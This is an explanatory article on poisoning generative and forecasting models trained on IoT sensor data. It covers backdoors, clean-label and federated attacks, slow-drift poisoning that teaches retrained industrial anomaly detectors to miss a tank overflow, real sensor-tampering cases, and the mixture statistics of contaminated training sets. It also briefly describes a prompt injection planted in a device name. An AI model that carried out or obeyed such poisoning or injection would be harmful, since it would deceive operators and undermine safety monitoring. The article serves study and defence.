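# Data poisoning of generative models trained on IoT sensor data

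## What is data poisoning, and how do sensor readings come to train a generative model?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. A generative model produces new data resembling its training data, such as a picture, a paragraph, a week of electricity demand or tomorrow's weather. Some of these models learn from the Internet of Things (IoT), a loose term for networked devices that measure something and transmit the measurement, such as traffic detectors, weather stations, electricity meters, wearables and cameras. The devices are often unguarded in streets, fields and private homes, and their readings are handled many times before they reach the model. Anyone who can alter a reading along the way may be able to change what the model produces.

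Most of what researchers know about poisoning comes from work on images and text. Few poisoning experiments have used generative models trained on data from real sensor networks. The closest involve a water-treatment plant and electricity forecasting, and their models flag anomalies or give a single forecast rather than sampling from a distribution.

### From a water tank to a training example

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down water purification plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It logs 51 sensor and machine states every second, including the depth of water in a tank, and these recordings have become a standard dataset for research on attacks. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) describes how data flow in such plants.

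A sensing element turns the depth into an electrical signal. Firmware, the software built into the device, then applies a calibration to turn the signal into a number. Someone next to the tank can disturb the element without touching any software, and someone who supplied the device or can reprogram it can change the number directly. The number then travels to a local computer. In a plant this is a programmable logic controller (PLC), which also runs the pumps and valves. In a home or a street it is usually a gateway, a box that gathers readings from many devices and passes them to the internet. An intruder on the cable or radio link can substitute values, and an intruder inside the gateway can rewrite everything that goes through it. Kravchik and colleagues consider an attack at the sensor end more realistic, because sensors are scattered over a large area while the PLC is in a guarded room.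 Spare sensors help against faults but much less against an attacker, because they share the same location and protection, and commonly the same supplier.

A plant then stores the readings in a historian, a server that records all readings and machine states, while a consumer system stores them in a cloud database. An employee with write access, the operator of the cloud service or a thief with a stolen password can alter last year's readings without affecting the plant, because the pumps have already acted on the true values. Tampering at the sensor, however, sends the false value to the controller and any monitoring software as well as the archive, so it has immediate effects that somebody may notice.

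Stored readings need preparation before they can train a model. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, list the sources a developer may have to combine: historian exports, archived sensor traces, files from engineers' workstations, alarm logs and operators' notes. To prepare the SWaT recordings, they deleted the timestamps, aligned the source files on their shared columns, converted everything to numbers, and removed invalid rows and seven columns that never changed. That left 449,919 rows of 44 columns. They then rescaled each column to run from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest values in the training data.

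Whoever can edit the cleaning code can therefore change the data without touching a single stored record. Rescaling also gives a lone reading more reach than one might expect. Suppose the recorded depths run from 200 to 1,000 millimetres, so that 600 becomes 0.5. Insert one false reading of 1,800 and 600 becomes 0.25, while every genuine depth now falls in the lower half of the scale. (A developer who looks at the extremes would catch this one easily.)

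Labelling is the step where a person or program marks what each record is. Ozbek and colleagues trained their detectors only on normal operation, so labelling meant deciding which rows counted as normal. Rows recorded during an attack can be included by mistake if labels are missing, event times do not match the readings, or exports are merged carelessly. A forecasting model needs no annotator because the correct answer for each example is what the sensor recorded later.

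Last, the developer cuts the series into windows, slices that each serve as one training example, with past values as input and later values as target. (Ozbek and colleagues used windows of 30 steps for a model that reconstructs its input, so their windows have no separate target.) Windows normally overlap. If a forecaster takes 12 past readings and predicts the next 12, and the window slides one step at a time, a single reading appears in 24 examples, 12 times as input and 12 times as target, so altering one reading in the archive alters 24 examples. But Kravchik and colleagues point out that if a detector is monitoring the data, the false value has to look plausible in every window that contains it, so the attacker ends up falsifying a much longer stretch than the part that matters.

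### The models at the end of the pipeline

Five kinds of model come up repeatedly in work on poisoned generators.

An autoregressive model generates a series one step at a time, with each step conditional on those before it. It writes the probability of a whole series as the product $p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_t p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$. Large language models do this with pieces of words, and the same method works with meter readings.

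In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses each training example into a probability distribution over a small set of hidden numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the example from a set of numbers drawn from that distribution. To generate a new example, the user draws hidden numbers at random and runs only the decoder.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns random noise into fake examples while another tries to tell the fakes from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025), a paper on weather forecasting, makes two common criticisms of GANs, that their training is unstable and that it suffers from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output.

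Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real examples in stages and teaching the model to reverse each stage. To generate a new example, the model starts from pure noise and applies the learned reversal repeatedly.

A sequence forecaster reads a window of past values and outputs the whole forecast in one pass. The same input always gives the same output.

The difference between giving one answer and sampling is easiest to see when the future is uncertain. Suppose a cold front has an even chance of arriving tomorrow, and the temperature will be 10 degrees if it arrives and 20 if it misses. A forecaster minimises its expected squared error by predicting 15, a temperature that will not occur. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes how the same averaging blurs whole weather maps. It presents an alternative model, $u_{n+1}=F(u_n, z_n, t_n)$, which takes the current state $u_n$, the time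 $t_n$ and some random noise $z_n$. Each draw of noise gives one possible next state. If the model is run a hundred times, about half the runs should come out near 10 and half near 20. Forecasters call such a set of runs an ensemble.

Several current weather models are generators that learn from measurements. *FourCastNet 3* samples an ensemble of forecasts. GenCast is an autoregressive diffusion model. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) explains that GenCast samples the weather one 12-hour step at a time, feeding each output back in as input, until it has a 15-day forecast. Walt, Kofinas and colleagues converted Aurora, an existing weather model that gives a single forecast, into one that samples an ensemble in *Xaurora* (October 2026).

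GenCast learns from weather stations only indirectly. Its developers first trained it on ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather, that blends observations with a physics-based model. In that blending, neighbouring observations and the physics would tend to offset a false reading from one thermometer. A generator trained on one building's meters lacks this protection.

Much of the evidence on poisoned sensor data comes from models that give a single forecast for each input. One reason is that most existing weather foundation models (large pretrained models that others adapt) work this way, as Walt and colleagues note. The other is that attacks on them are easier to measure, because an experimenter can compute the distance between the forecast and the series the attacker wanted. A sampler can give a different forecast on each run, so the experimenter has to compare whole distributions,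 and it is not obvious whether an attack has worked if, say, three runs in ten follow the attacker's pattern. Generated weather is hard to score even without an attacker. *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2025) reports that the usual validation loss did not fully reflect how realistic or skilful the samples were, and that the standard image-quality score does not apply to weather data. The model's developers chose among versions of it by looking at forecasts of several past events.

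Papers such as *BadTime* (2025), on multichannel series, and *Mind the Intention* (2026), on power distribution networks, attack forecasting models. Calling a forecaster generative stretches the term when it gives only a single answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, separates predictive from generative AI, and such a forecaster would most naturally count as predictive. The wider usage is defensible here because the forecaster outputs a whole new series and the poison enters through the same pipeline. However, we can't infer from the measured effect on one forecast how far the same poison would shift a distribution.

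### What counts as poisoning

In a data poisoning attack, on the definition that Vassilev and colleagues give, an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Kravchik and colleagues write the attacker's problem as one optimisation inside another. Slightly simplified:

$$\min_{D_p}\; L_{\text{attack}}(w^*) \quad\text{where}\quad w^*=\arg\min_w\; L_{\text{train}}(D \cup D_p,\, w)$$

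Here $D$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poisoned data, and $w$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer sets $w$ by training in good faith on $D$ and $D_p$ together. The attacker can influence $w$ only by choosing $D_p$ so that training produces bad parameters $w^*$.

What the attacker wants from $w^*$ varies. The crudest aim is general degradation, which the literature calls an availability or untargeted attack: the model becomes bad at everything, and ordinary performance checks usually reveal it. A more selective attacker wants a chosen change and leaves the rest alone. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates a simple case with records of electricity demand. Pick some percentage of the past values at random, raise each by a fixed percentage, and a forecaster fitted to the result often overestimates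 demand. (The forecaster there is a linear regression that gives one forecast.)

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The founding example is BadNets, a 2017 paper on image classification. BadNets added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned to assign that class to any picture with the patch, while still classifying other pictures normally. In a forecasting model, the trigger would be a pattern in recent readings, and the attacker would want the model to respond by predicting a particular future series, called the target pattern.

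Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. This is difficult with sensors because the attacker must still be able to put the trigger into the live stream months after the poisoning, either by keeping control of a compromised device or by choosing a trigger that can occur in the physical world. Physical triggers are possible for images, at least. Vassilev and colleagues cite a face-recognition attack that used sunglasses and earrings.

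Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries and see the answers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. Kravchik and colleagues assumed a white box, arguing that this is not unrealistic because states often sponsor attacks on industrial plants. Ozbek and colleagues assumed a grey box, in which the attacker knows how the developer prepares the data and roughly how the detector works.

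An attacker's access to the training data matters at least as much as the attacker's knowledge. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels. This arises when someone else does the labelling, as when antivirus companies label suspicious files that the public submits. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the result in their survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, as a change to the input features that leaves the original label in place.

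The idea of a clean-label attack, which alters inputs but leaves labels untouched, fits forecasting poorly. A forecaster's "label" is a later reading, and when training windows overlap, the same reading can be an input in one example and a target in another. Someone who edits the raw archive therefore can't alter the inputs without also altering targets, unless the model uses the edited channel only as an input and doesn't predict it. Someone who edits the data after it has been split into windows can alter the inputs alone. This distinction matters when interpreting papers on clean-label attacks against time series.

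In federated learning, devices train on their own data and send only model updates to a server, which combines them into a shared model. The server never sees the readings, so it cannot inspect them. A participant can poison its local data. It can also send a doctored update without touching the data, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. In *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on power grids, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with doctored updates in federated forecasting of electricity demand. They note that customers like federated learning because it keeps their consumption private, and that it reduces the influence of any single bad participant but gives attackers more entry points.

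### Faults, live attacks and malicious prompts

Sensors can stick, lose calibration and drop readings without any attacker, and the process they measure drifts as equipment ages and seasons change. A model trained on faulty data may learn something false, and the damage can look just like the damage from an attack. An attack differs in intent, which affects the data only through the attacker's choice of which readings to alter and how. Ozbek and colleagues offer some evidence that this choice matters. When they mixed recordings of real attacks into the normal training data of 11 anomaly detectors, several got much worse at telling attacks from normal operation, especially those that judge a reading by its distance from its neighbours. Adding random noise to the same number of normal rows had comparatively little effect. However, the noise was small, with a standard deviation 0.15 times that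 of each column, and they note that the result covers only that setting. It may not hold for much larger disturbances, such as a sensor stuck at zero for a month.

An attacker can also leave the training data alone and feed false readings to a model already in use, which is usually called evasion. Many demand forecasters fetch temperatures from an online weather service, and Agah and colleagues report that an error of even one degree in that feed can cause a large over- or underestimate of demand. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) studies attackers of this type who can query a forecasting service but know nothing about its parameters.

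Agah and colleagues describe evasion and poisoning with a single formula, in which the attacker picks a small change to the data that makes the model's loss as large as possible. They distinguish the two by when the attacker makes the change. I think the formula hides the important difference, which is that poisoning changes the model's parameters, while evasion targets a model in use and leaves them fixed. A poisoned model therefore stays poisoned after the attacker stops, whereas evasion works only as long as the false input continues.

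(Power engineers also speak of "false data injection", which overlaps with both. Agah and colleagues found that authors keep "poisoning" for attacks on machine learning specifically.)

Prompt injection is a live attack. A language model receives its instructions and any outside material as one text, so an attacker who controls some of the outside material can plant instructions there. For example, if a language model summarises a building's device logs, an attacker could rename a thermostat "ignore the alarms above". This attack works through the text the model reads at the time and does not change the model's parameters.

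### The false reading that ends up in the archive

All these distinctions are harder to apply when a system retrains on its own operating data. For example, a sensor sends a false water level on Monday. The controller acts on it, and the historian stores it. On Friday the developer retrains the model on the week's records, including the false level. It is then unclear whether the false reading counts as evasion or poisoning.

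Kravchik and colleagues built their experiments around this loop. Their model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses readings and reconstructs them, and it raises an alarm when the reconstruction stays too far from the reading. It is not used to generate data. Plants retrain such detectors because the process drifts. In one earlier study that Kravchik and colleagues cite, the drift between two recordings of the same testbed made the old detector useless. The attacker in their experiments controls one sensor and wants eventually to report, say, a low level in a full tank, so that the tank overflows without an alarm. Sending that value immediately would set off the detector, so the attacker moves the readings toward it in small steps, and the detector learns at each retraining to treat the latest step as normal.

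The retraining is assumed to use only data that raised no alert, which makes this harder for the attacker and limits how far each step can go. The earlier paper *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) makes the same assumption.

The attack still often succeeded. On seven simulated SWaT attacks, a simple method that moves part of the way toward the final value each time worked on all seven when the detector processed two time steps at once, and on six when it processed 30. The attack needed more poisoned sequences, each a whole stretch of signal, with the longer window (between 5 and 39, up from between 1 and 11). These conditions favoured the attacker, because the attacker knew the detector completely and knew when to inject the poison, and the detector modelled only the handful of channels that each attack involved.

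The same reading can be part of both a live attack and data poisoning. On Monday it manipulates the controller. On Friday it changes the model's parameters during retraining, which is poisoning if the attacker meant it to reach the training set. If the attacker only wanted to flood the floor on Monday, the change to the model counts as an accident. This is a slightly absurd consequence of defining poisoning by intent, and a developer cleaning the archive should ignore the distinction because the bytes are the same. Intent does matter when interpreting experiments, because an attacker who plans for retraining keeps each step small enough to pass the filter. A careless attacker's readings trigger the alarm and are excluded from the training data if the filter works. It failed to exclude the mislabelled attack periods that worry Ozbek and colleagues.

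Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on retrained industrial detectors as availability poisoning, which degrades a model's performance generally. But the attacker in Kravchik's version tries to create one specific blind spot while avoiding false alarms on everything else, which looks more like a targeted attack under NIST's own definitions.

The loop also occurs outside factories, and each retraining gives attackers another opportunity to poison the model. In 2016, users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which updated itself from Twitter conversations, and the company took it down in less than a day. For weather, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* describes an operational version of GenCast that its developers fine-tune (train further) on newer data running up to the start of each forecast year. None of these experiments tested the slow-drift attack on a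 generator that samples, so how readily one would follow the drift is unknown.

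## How can sensor data be corrupted before training, and has it happened?

People have tampered with real sensors to collect insurance payments, to make their own work look better by lowering pollution figures, and, in one unsolved French case, probably to win a bet. Courts in the United States and China have jailed some of them. None of the known cases seems to have involved machine learning, but the false readings entered official records, where developers often look for training data.

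### The air around the sensor

The least technical method is to change what the sensor measures. The attacker has to get close to the device but needs no password or knowledge of computers. The sensor keeps working properly, so a cryptographic signature on its readings would still be valid.

Météo-France, the national weather service, runs a station at Charles de Gaulle airport outside Paris. At about 6:30 pm on 6 April 2026, its temperature reading rose by four degrees in twelve minutes and fell back five minutes later, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). On 15 April, the reading fell from 18.8 °C in the late afternoon to 16.9 °C, then jumped again, to 21.9 °C within twelve minutes, according to station data in The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*.

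Both jumps set the highest temperature of the day. Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, settled its daily Paris temperature bets on the high recorded at this one station. The contracts for the two days drew about $1.4 million in bets. One trader staked $119 on 15 April and made a $21,398 profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). For 6 April, CNN's Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report a $14,000 win in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, while Clubic reports $16,500.

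Nobody has publicly established the cause. Weather enthusiasts suggested a battery-powered hair dryer and the press liked the idea, but it remains a guess. Météo-France cited "physical findings on one of our instruments", along with its analysis of the data, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026). Getting to the instrument would have been easy. Clubic describes a barrier one metre high beside a public road, with no camera pointed at it. (The shelter has since acquired a small pink padlock.)

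Outsiders noticed the anomalies. Members of Infoclimat, an association of climate enthusiasts, flagged the first spike that same evening. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist, also reported the anomalies. He watches the station closely because his company certifies insurance policies there that pay out when the weather meets set conditions. Other stations in the area recorded nothing similar. Few sensors are watched this closely, so the same trick on a warehouse thermometer might have gone unnoticed.

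Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging tampering with an automated data-processing system. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May 2026 and assigned it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the national gambling regulator, ANJ. The investigation also drew attention to Polymarket, which did not verify its users' identities. On 16 July the regulator ordered internet providers to block the site in France, according to CommentCaMarche's *C'est terminé pour Polymarket* (2026). Polymarket has said it is in dialogue with the cybercrime unit. No arrest or charge seems to have been made public by early October 2026.

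The station's minute-by-minute readings end up in public databases, according to *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d'un scandale crypto*, an article on the investors' website Zonebourse. There is no evidence that a generative model has trained on the two spikes. If one did, the share of false data would depend on the form in which the developer kept the readings. If each spike lasted 17 minutes, 34 of April's 43,200 minute-by-minute readings would be false, fewer than one in a thousand. In a table of daily maximum temperatures, 2 of the 30 values would be false, almost 7%, and the month's average maximum would be about 0.2 degrees too high. Hourly averages would dilute the spikes.

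Hallali pointed out that humidity at the station also fell sharply during the second spike. Heating the air without adding moisture would have this effect. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%. In that case, the temperature and humidity readings would have stayed consistent with each other, but both would have misrepresented the weather. An intruder who changed only the temperature in a database would have left the humidity unchanged, and a check on how the two vary together might catch the mismatch.

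Tampering with rain gauges in the western United States lasted much longer. Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, two farmers from Springfield, Colorado, wanted money from federal crop insurance that pays out when rainfall is below normal. Between July 2016 and June 2017, they and others covered gauges with farm equipment, cut wires and blocked collectors, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado). Some gauges belonged to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The prosecutors mention only Colorado, but a CBS report excerpted in Superpunch's *Ranchers convicted of tampering with rain gauges to defraud the federal government* (2024) also lists gauges in Syracuse, Coolidge and Elkhart, Kansas.

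Both men pleaded guilty. The court sentenced Jagers to six months in prison and Esch to two, and ordered them to repay a combined $3.1 million. They agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims, which remain allegations except for what the men admitted in their guilty pleas. The prosecutors do not explain how the tampering was first discovered, but a whistle-blower had filed a civil suit in 2020, well before the criminal case. The whistle-blower's estate will receive about $500,000.

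A covered rain gauge reads zero, which is also the most common reading in dry country, so the false value is much harder to spot than a thermometer reading that jumps five degrees at dusk. A cut wire is easier to detect because readings stop arriving. A blocked gauge could also lower the rainfall estimate for land miles away, because the insurance programme calculates an index for each square of a grid from rainfall data that NOAA's Climate Prediction Center compiles from many stations. Such gridded data are a natural choice for training a rainfall model, but nobody has publicly traced the false readings into such a model.

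In the Chinese city of Xi'an, officials tampered with sensors that measured their own work. China's Supreme People's Court published the facts in 2018 as Guiding Case 104. When an air-quality station in the Chang'an district moved in February 2016, the head of the district's environmental monitoring service kept a key and noted the computer's password. Over the next month, he and his colleagues repeatedly went in and blocked the air sampler with cotton yarn. On 5 March, the environment ministry noticed during a routine data review that the station's values were clearly too low. Two of the men then deleted surveillance footage. In June 2017, a court in Xi'an sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

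The court convicted them of damaging a computer information system, although they had used cotton yarn to interfere with the readings. The French complaint alleges a similar offence. Prosecutors can apparently treat interference with the air next to a sensor as interference with a computer, a charge that fits the harm better than trespass. By the time the ministry noticed, the Xi'an readings had gone to the national monitoring centre and onto a public website, and they were used in rankings of 74 Chinese cities. It is unknown whether they also reached a model's training set.

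### A false signal inside the sensor

An attacker can also disturb the sensing element with something it isn't meant to measure. In the classic demonstration, a 2017 attack called WALNUT, Timothy Trippel and colleagues used sound to control accelerometers, the chips that measure movement in phones and fitness bands.

An accelerometer of this type contains a microscopic weight on springs. Movement displaces the weight, a circuit turns the displacement into a voltage, and a converter samples the voltage at regular intervals. Sound at the right pitch makes the weight vibrate too. The vibration ought to average out to nothing, but two design weaknesses can prevent that. If the amplifier clips one side of the wave more than the other, a constant error remains. And if the converter catches the wave at nearly the same point of its cycle every time, the samples look like a steady or slowly changing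 acceleration. A wave of frequency $f$, sampled $f_s$ times a second, looks like a wave of frequency

$$f_{\text{apparent}} = |f - n f_s|$$

where $n$ is the whole number that makes the result smallest. A vibration far too fast to be human movement can therefore look like walking.

Trippel and colleagues used sound to attack 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They could push the output of 75% of the models off its true value and control the output of 65%. With a five-dollar speaker, they made a Fitbit count steps that nobody had taken. They did not train a machine learning model on the corrupted readings.

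The attacker must be within range of the sound and know which chip the device contains. The attack affects one device, or a few close together, for as long as the sound lasts. It leaves no trace in software logs, because the software runs normally. A second sensor of a different make may give a different reading, since each model responds to different pitches. Trippel and colleagues also proposed sampling at irregular intervals, which disrupts the regular pattern that the false signal depends on. Putting a pie tin over a rain gauge, which the CBS report also describes, is much easier than signal injection, and no criminal case of signal injection into a sensor network seems to be public.

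### Firmware that produces the wrong number

Whoever controls a device's firmware controls every number it sends. An attacker can gain that control through physical access to the device's maintenance port, access to the manufacturer's update system, or a flaw that can be exploited remotely. The false readings can be as smooth and plausible as the attacker likes, and they continue until somebody replaces the firmware.

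An FBI bulletin from 2010, which the journalist Brian Krebs made public in 2012, described altered smart meters in Puerto Rico. The FBI believed that former employees of the meter manufacturer and employees of the utility were charging households $300 to $1,000 to reprogram their meters to record less electricity than they used. It estimated that the fraud could cost the utility up to $400 million a year. A generative model trained on those meters' readings would produce synthetic households that use too little electricity. Evidence of such fraud lies outside the meters, because the electricity that leaves a substation no longer matches the total that the meters record.

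An attacker who can exploit a flaw remotely may reach a whole product line instead of one device. In October 2026, hackers reportedly raised refrigeration temperatures to 50 °C in around 400 French supermarkets and spoiled the food, according to IBTimes UK's *French PM Lecornu Orders Probe After 'Unprecedented' Cyberattack Heats Supermarket Fridges* (2026). Investigators are looking at a possible vulnerability in equipment from Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. The hackers apparently attacked the cooling, and there are no reports that they falsified readings. If the thermometers were working, they accurately recorded the temperatures the hackers caused, so a developer could not remove those readings from the archive by looking for broken sensors.

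### Gateways, archives and outside suppliers

An intruder in a gateway or an industrial controller can keep the false readings from many sensors consistent with one another. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, did this more than 15 years ago. Ralph Langner's 2013 analysis, *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes how one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it tampered with the machines. The loop was meant to deceive the plant's monitoring in real time, but an archive fed from the same controller would have stored it too. Exact repetition is easy to spot because real measurements of a running process hardly ever repeat for long, though a more careful intruder could add a little noise to disguise it.

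Someone with write access to the archive can alter years of readings in an afternoon. The only traces are an entry in the access log, unless the attacker deletes it, and differences from any surviving older copy.

The developer may not own all the relevant archives. In their review, Agah and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Liang and colleagues, who altered the training data of a model that forecasts electricity demand. They changed past demand, past temperatures, or both, and each version of the attack could distort the forecasts even with detectors in place. Since the temperatures often come from an outside weather service, an attacker could do harm without entering the utility's systems. The review also describes a 2023 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues poisoned the environmental data used to predict a power plant's output. They did this online, which reduced the heavy computation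 such attacks usually need. Both experiments targeted models that predict power supply or demand, not generative models that sample from a distribution.

### False devices

Some networks accept readings from anyone who registers a device. Owners of home weather stations and air-quality monitors upload readings to shared maps, and navigation apps estimate traffic from the phones of people on the road. An attacker can add new sensors to these networks without having to compromise anyone else's.

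In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin, and published footage in which Google Maps showed a traffic jam on nearly empty streets. The phones reported their true positions, and the error was in treating 99 phones as 99 vehicles. In 2016 Gang Wang and colleagues created false congestion on the navigation app Waze without physical phones, using software to simulate large numbers of vehicles. Neither project studied how the false traffic data affected model training.

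False devices distort data most easily where there are few genuine ones. If a map shows the median reading from all the air-quality monitors in a district, four false monitors can determine the result in a village with three genuine ones, but they hardly matter in a city with two hundred. Where sensors are scarce, developers are also most tempted to accept whatever data exist. False devices can leave traces, such as dozens of registrations on one day from one internet address, or readings that rise and fall together.

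### False labels

An attacker can also leave the sensor readings intact and change only their labels. For example, a model that generates heart-rate series might train on data from wearables whose owners label each stretch as sleeping, walking or running. If an attacker swaps the sleeping and running labels, the model will produce a running heart rate when asked for a sleeping one. This attack requires access only to the labels, which the wearer supplies in many consumer products.

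In sensor archives, a label is often an event-log entry that covers a whole period. SWaT records a water-treatment plant every second, so moving the recorded end of a fault by one hour would relabel 3,600 rows. Quality flags are labels too. If a developer discards every reading that a weather service flags as suspect, someone could return a false reading to the training data by clearing its flag, or remove a genuine heatwave by adding flags. Tests of the readings alone cannot find either change, because the readings are unchanged. Detecting it requires comparing the labels with older versions of the log or with a second annotator's opinion. There seems to be no public case of someone deliberately mislabelling sensor data to influence a model.

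### Has poisoned sensor data changed a deployed generator?

No one has publicly confirmed a case of poisoned IoT readings changing the output of a deployed generative model. The nearest precedent is the chatbot Tay, which learned from text rather than sensor readings. Agah and colleagues cite many experiments with poisoned load, weather and meter data but no real incident. They also found far less research on poisoning than on evasion, which they attribute to a common assumption that the training process is secure.

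The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. To confirm one, an investigator would have to identify the false readings, show that they were in the training set, and show that they changed the model's behavior. In Paris, Colorado and Xi'an, it is at least partly possible to identify the false readings. Showing that they were used in training requires a developer's records, which nobody involved had a reason to request. The effects might also go unreported because they have no obvious victim, as when a weather generator makes April evenings near one Paris runway slightly too warm.

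The known cases are also a biased sample, because crude tampering is easier to catch. A slow drift, like the one Kravchik and colleagues simulated against industrial detectors, would have been much harder for Infoclimat's members to notice.

A better reason to think that deliberate poisoning of this kind has been rare is that it pays badly. Someone who heats a thermometer to win a bet can collect the same night, whereas someone who poisons a model has to wait for a developer to retrain it, hope that the altered readings survive cleaning, and then find a way to profit from the changed output. Poisoning would pay better if insurers or electricity traders began to settle contracts directly on a generative model's forecasts.

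## How can altered records change a model's output without any trigger?

A generator is trained to reproduce the statistics of its training data, so false readings that survive cleaning can change its output by shifting those statistics. The attacker doesn't have to plant a trigger or supply a special input later.

### The mixture

Suppose genuine records follow a distribution $p$, the attacker's records follow another distribution $q$, and the attacker supplies a share $\alpha$ of all the training records. The training set then follows

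$$r = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,q$$

Many generators train by maximum likelihood, adjusting their parameters to make the average log-probability of the training records as high as possible. With plenty of data, no distribution scores better than $r$ itself, so a model that fits its data well learns $r$. The calculation doesn't distinguish genuine records from false ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) traces the formula for $r$ to a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber.

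Altering a fraction $\alpha$ of the records by a fixed amount shifts their average in proportion to $\alpha$. If 2% of a weather station's evening temperatures are five degrees too high, the average evening is 0.1 degrees too warm. A generator that samples would make about 2% of evenings five degrees too warm and the rest normal. A forecaster that minimises squared error would add about 0.1 degrees to every evening, unless something in its inputs distinguishes the altered evenings.

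An attacker who supplies a small share of all records can still supply a large share of those for a particular condition. For example, an attacker who supplies 1% of the records might place them all on nights below −15 °C. If such nights make up 1% of the genuine records, about half of the training data for very cold nights comes from the attacker.

An attacker can make a rare event look much more common by adding a small share of false records. Suppose a river gauge shows a flood in one hour out of 1,000. If the attacker supplies 1% of the records and all of them show a flood, the frequency rises to 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the true rate. If the added records show no floods, the rate only falls from 0.1% to 0.099%. But an attacker with write access to the archive can remove floods altogether by changing just ten records in 10,000. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness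 in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) draws this distinction more generally, between Huber's model, in which the attacker can only add records, and a stronger one in which the attacker sees the data first and can modify it.

Mixing can also create an association between two sensors. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the first sensor and $\nu$ the mean of the second, with a subscript for whose records they describe. The covariance, which measures how far the two readings rise and fall together, becomes

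$$\text{Cov}_r = (1-\alpha)\,\text{Cov}_p + \alpha\,\text{Cov}_q + \alpha(1-\alpha)(\mu_p-\mu_q)(\nu_p-\nu_q)$$

The last term can be large even when the sensors show no association within the genuine records or within the attacker's. Suppose two sensors' readings are independent within each set, and the attacker's records make up 5% of the data, with both readings centred three standard deviations too high. The correlation between the sensors across all the data then rises from 0 to about 0.3. Checking each channel separately might still expose the attack, because each channel's standard deviation grows by 19%.

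### Do trained generators follow the mixture?

Evidence that altered records can change a model's output without a trigger comes from images and from tables about people. In *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, Gligić and Farahi (2026) trained three kinds of generator on 10,000 images, of which 40% were handwritten digits and 60% were characters from other scripts. The generators were: a VAE, a normalising flow (a model that reshapes random noise through a series of reversible steps), and a generative moment matching network, which adjusts its samples until their statistics match the data. With ordinary training objectives, all three learned mixtures that kept much of the material from the other scripts.

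One experiment varied the share of foreign characters in a flow model's training data and measured how far the model's output was from clean digits. When foreign characters made up 80% of the data, a flow trained with one standard objective had a distance of 0.046, about 84 times the 0.00055 of a flow trained with knowledge of which images were digits.

A developer might hope that a robust loss, which limits the influence of records far from the fit, would solve the problem. It helps only so much. In a simulated regression with a true slope of 2 and clusters of outliers, Gligić and Farahi got an average slope of 0.92 from least squares and 1.32 from Huber's robust loss. They also predicted the strength of concrete that had cured for 28 days, after mixing in samples that had cured for a week or less and deleting the column that gave the age. With 60% young samples, the robust loss did no better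 than the ordinary one (test errors of 0.77 and 0.76). Young concrete is weaker, but its strength is still a perfectly ordinary value for concrete. Plausible false readings from a sensor would escape a robust loss in the same way. (The concrete model gives one prediction per input.)

Their remedy requires a person to check a small random sample of the records. Every record gets a rough score for how genuine it looks, and the errors found in the sample are used to correct the scores across the whole set. With 10% of the images checked, this cut the flow's distance from clean digits 21-fold at 60% contamination. But no attacker chose the contaminants, and they were characters from another script, which a person can recognise at a glance, while nobody can tell by looking whether a five-year-old thermometer reading is genuine.

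Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, used data closer to sensor tables. They flipped labels in three tables about people, covering income, law students and bank loans, and trained a GAN, a VAE and a normalising flow on the altered tables. They then trained classifiers on the generated rows and tested them on real ones. The accuracy of a small neural network fell on average by 2.9% with 10% of the training labels flipped, by 4.3% with 30% flipped, and by 44% with 50% flipped.

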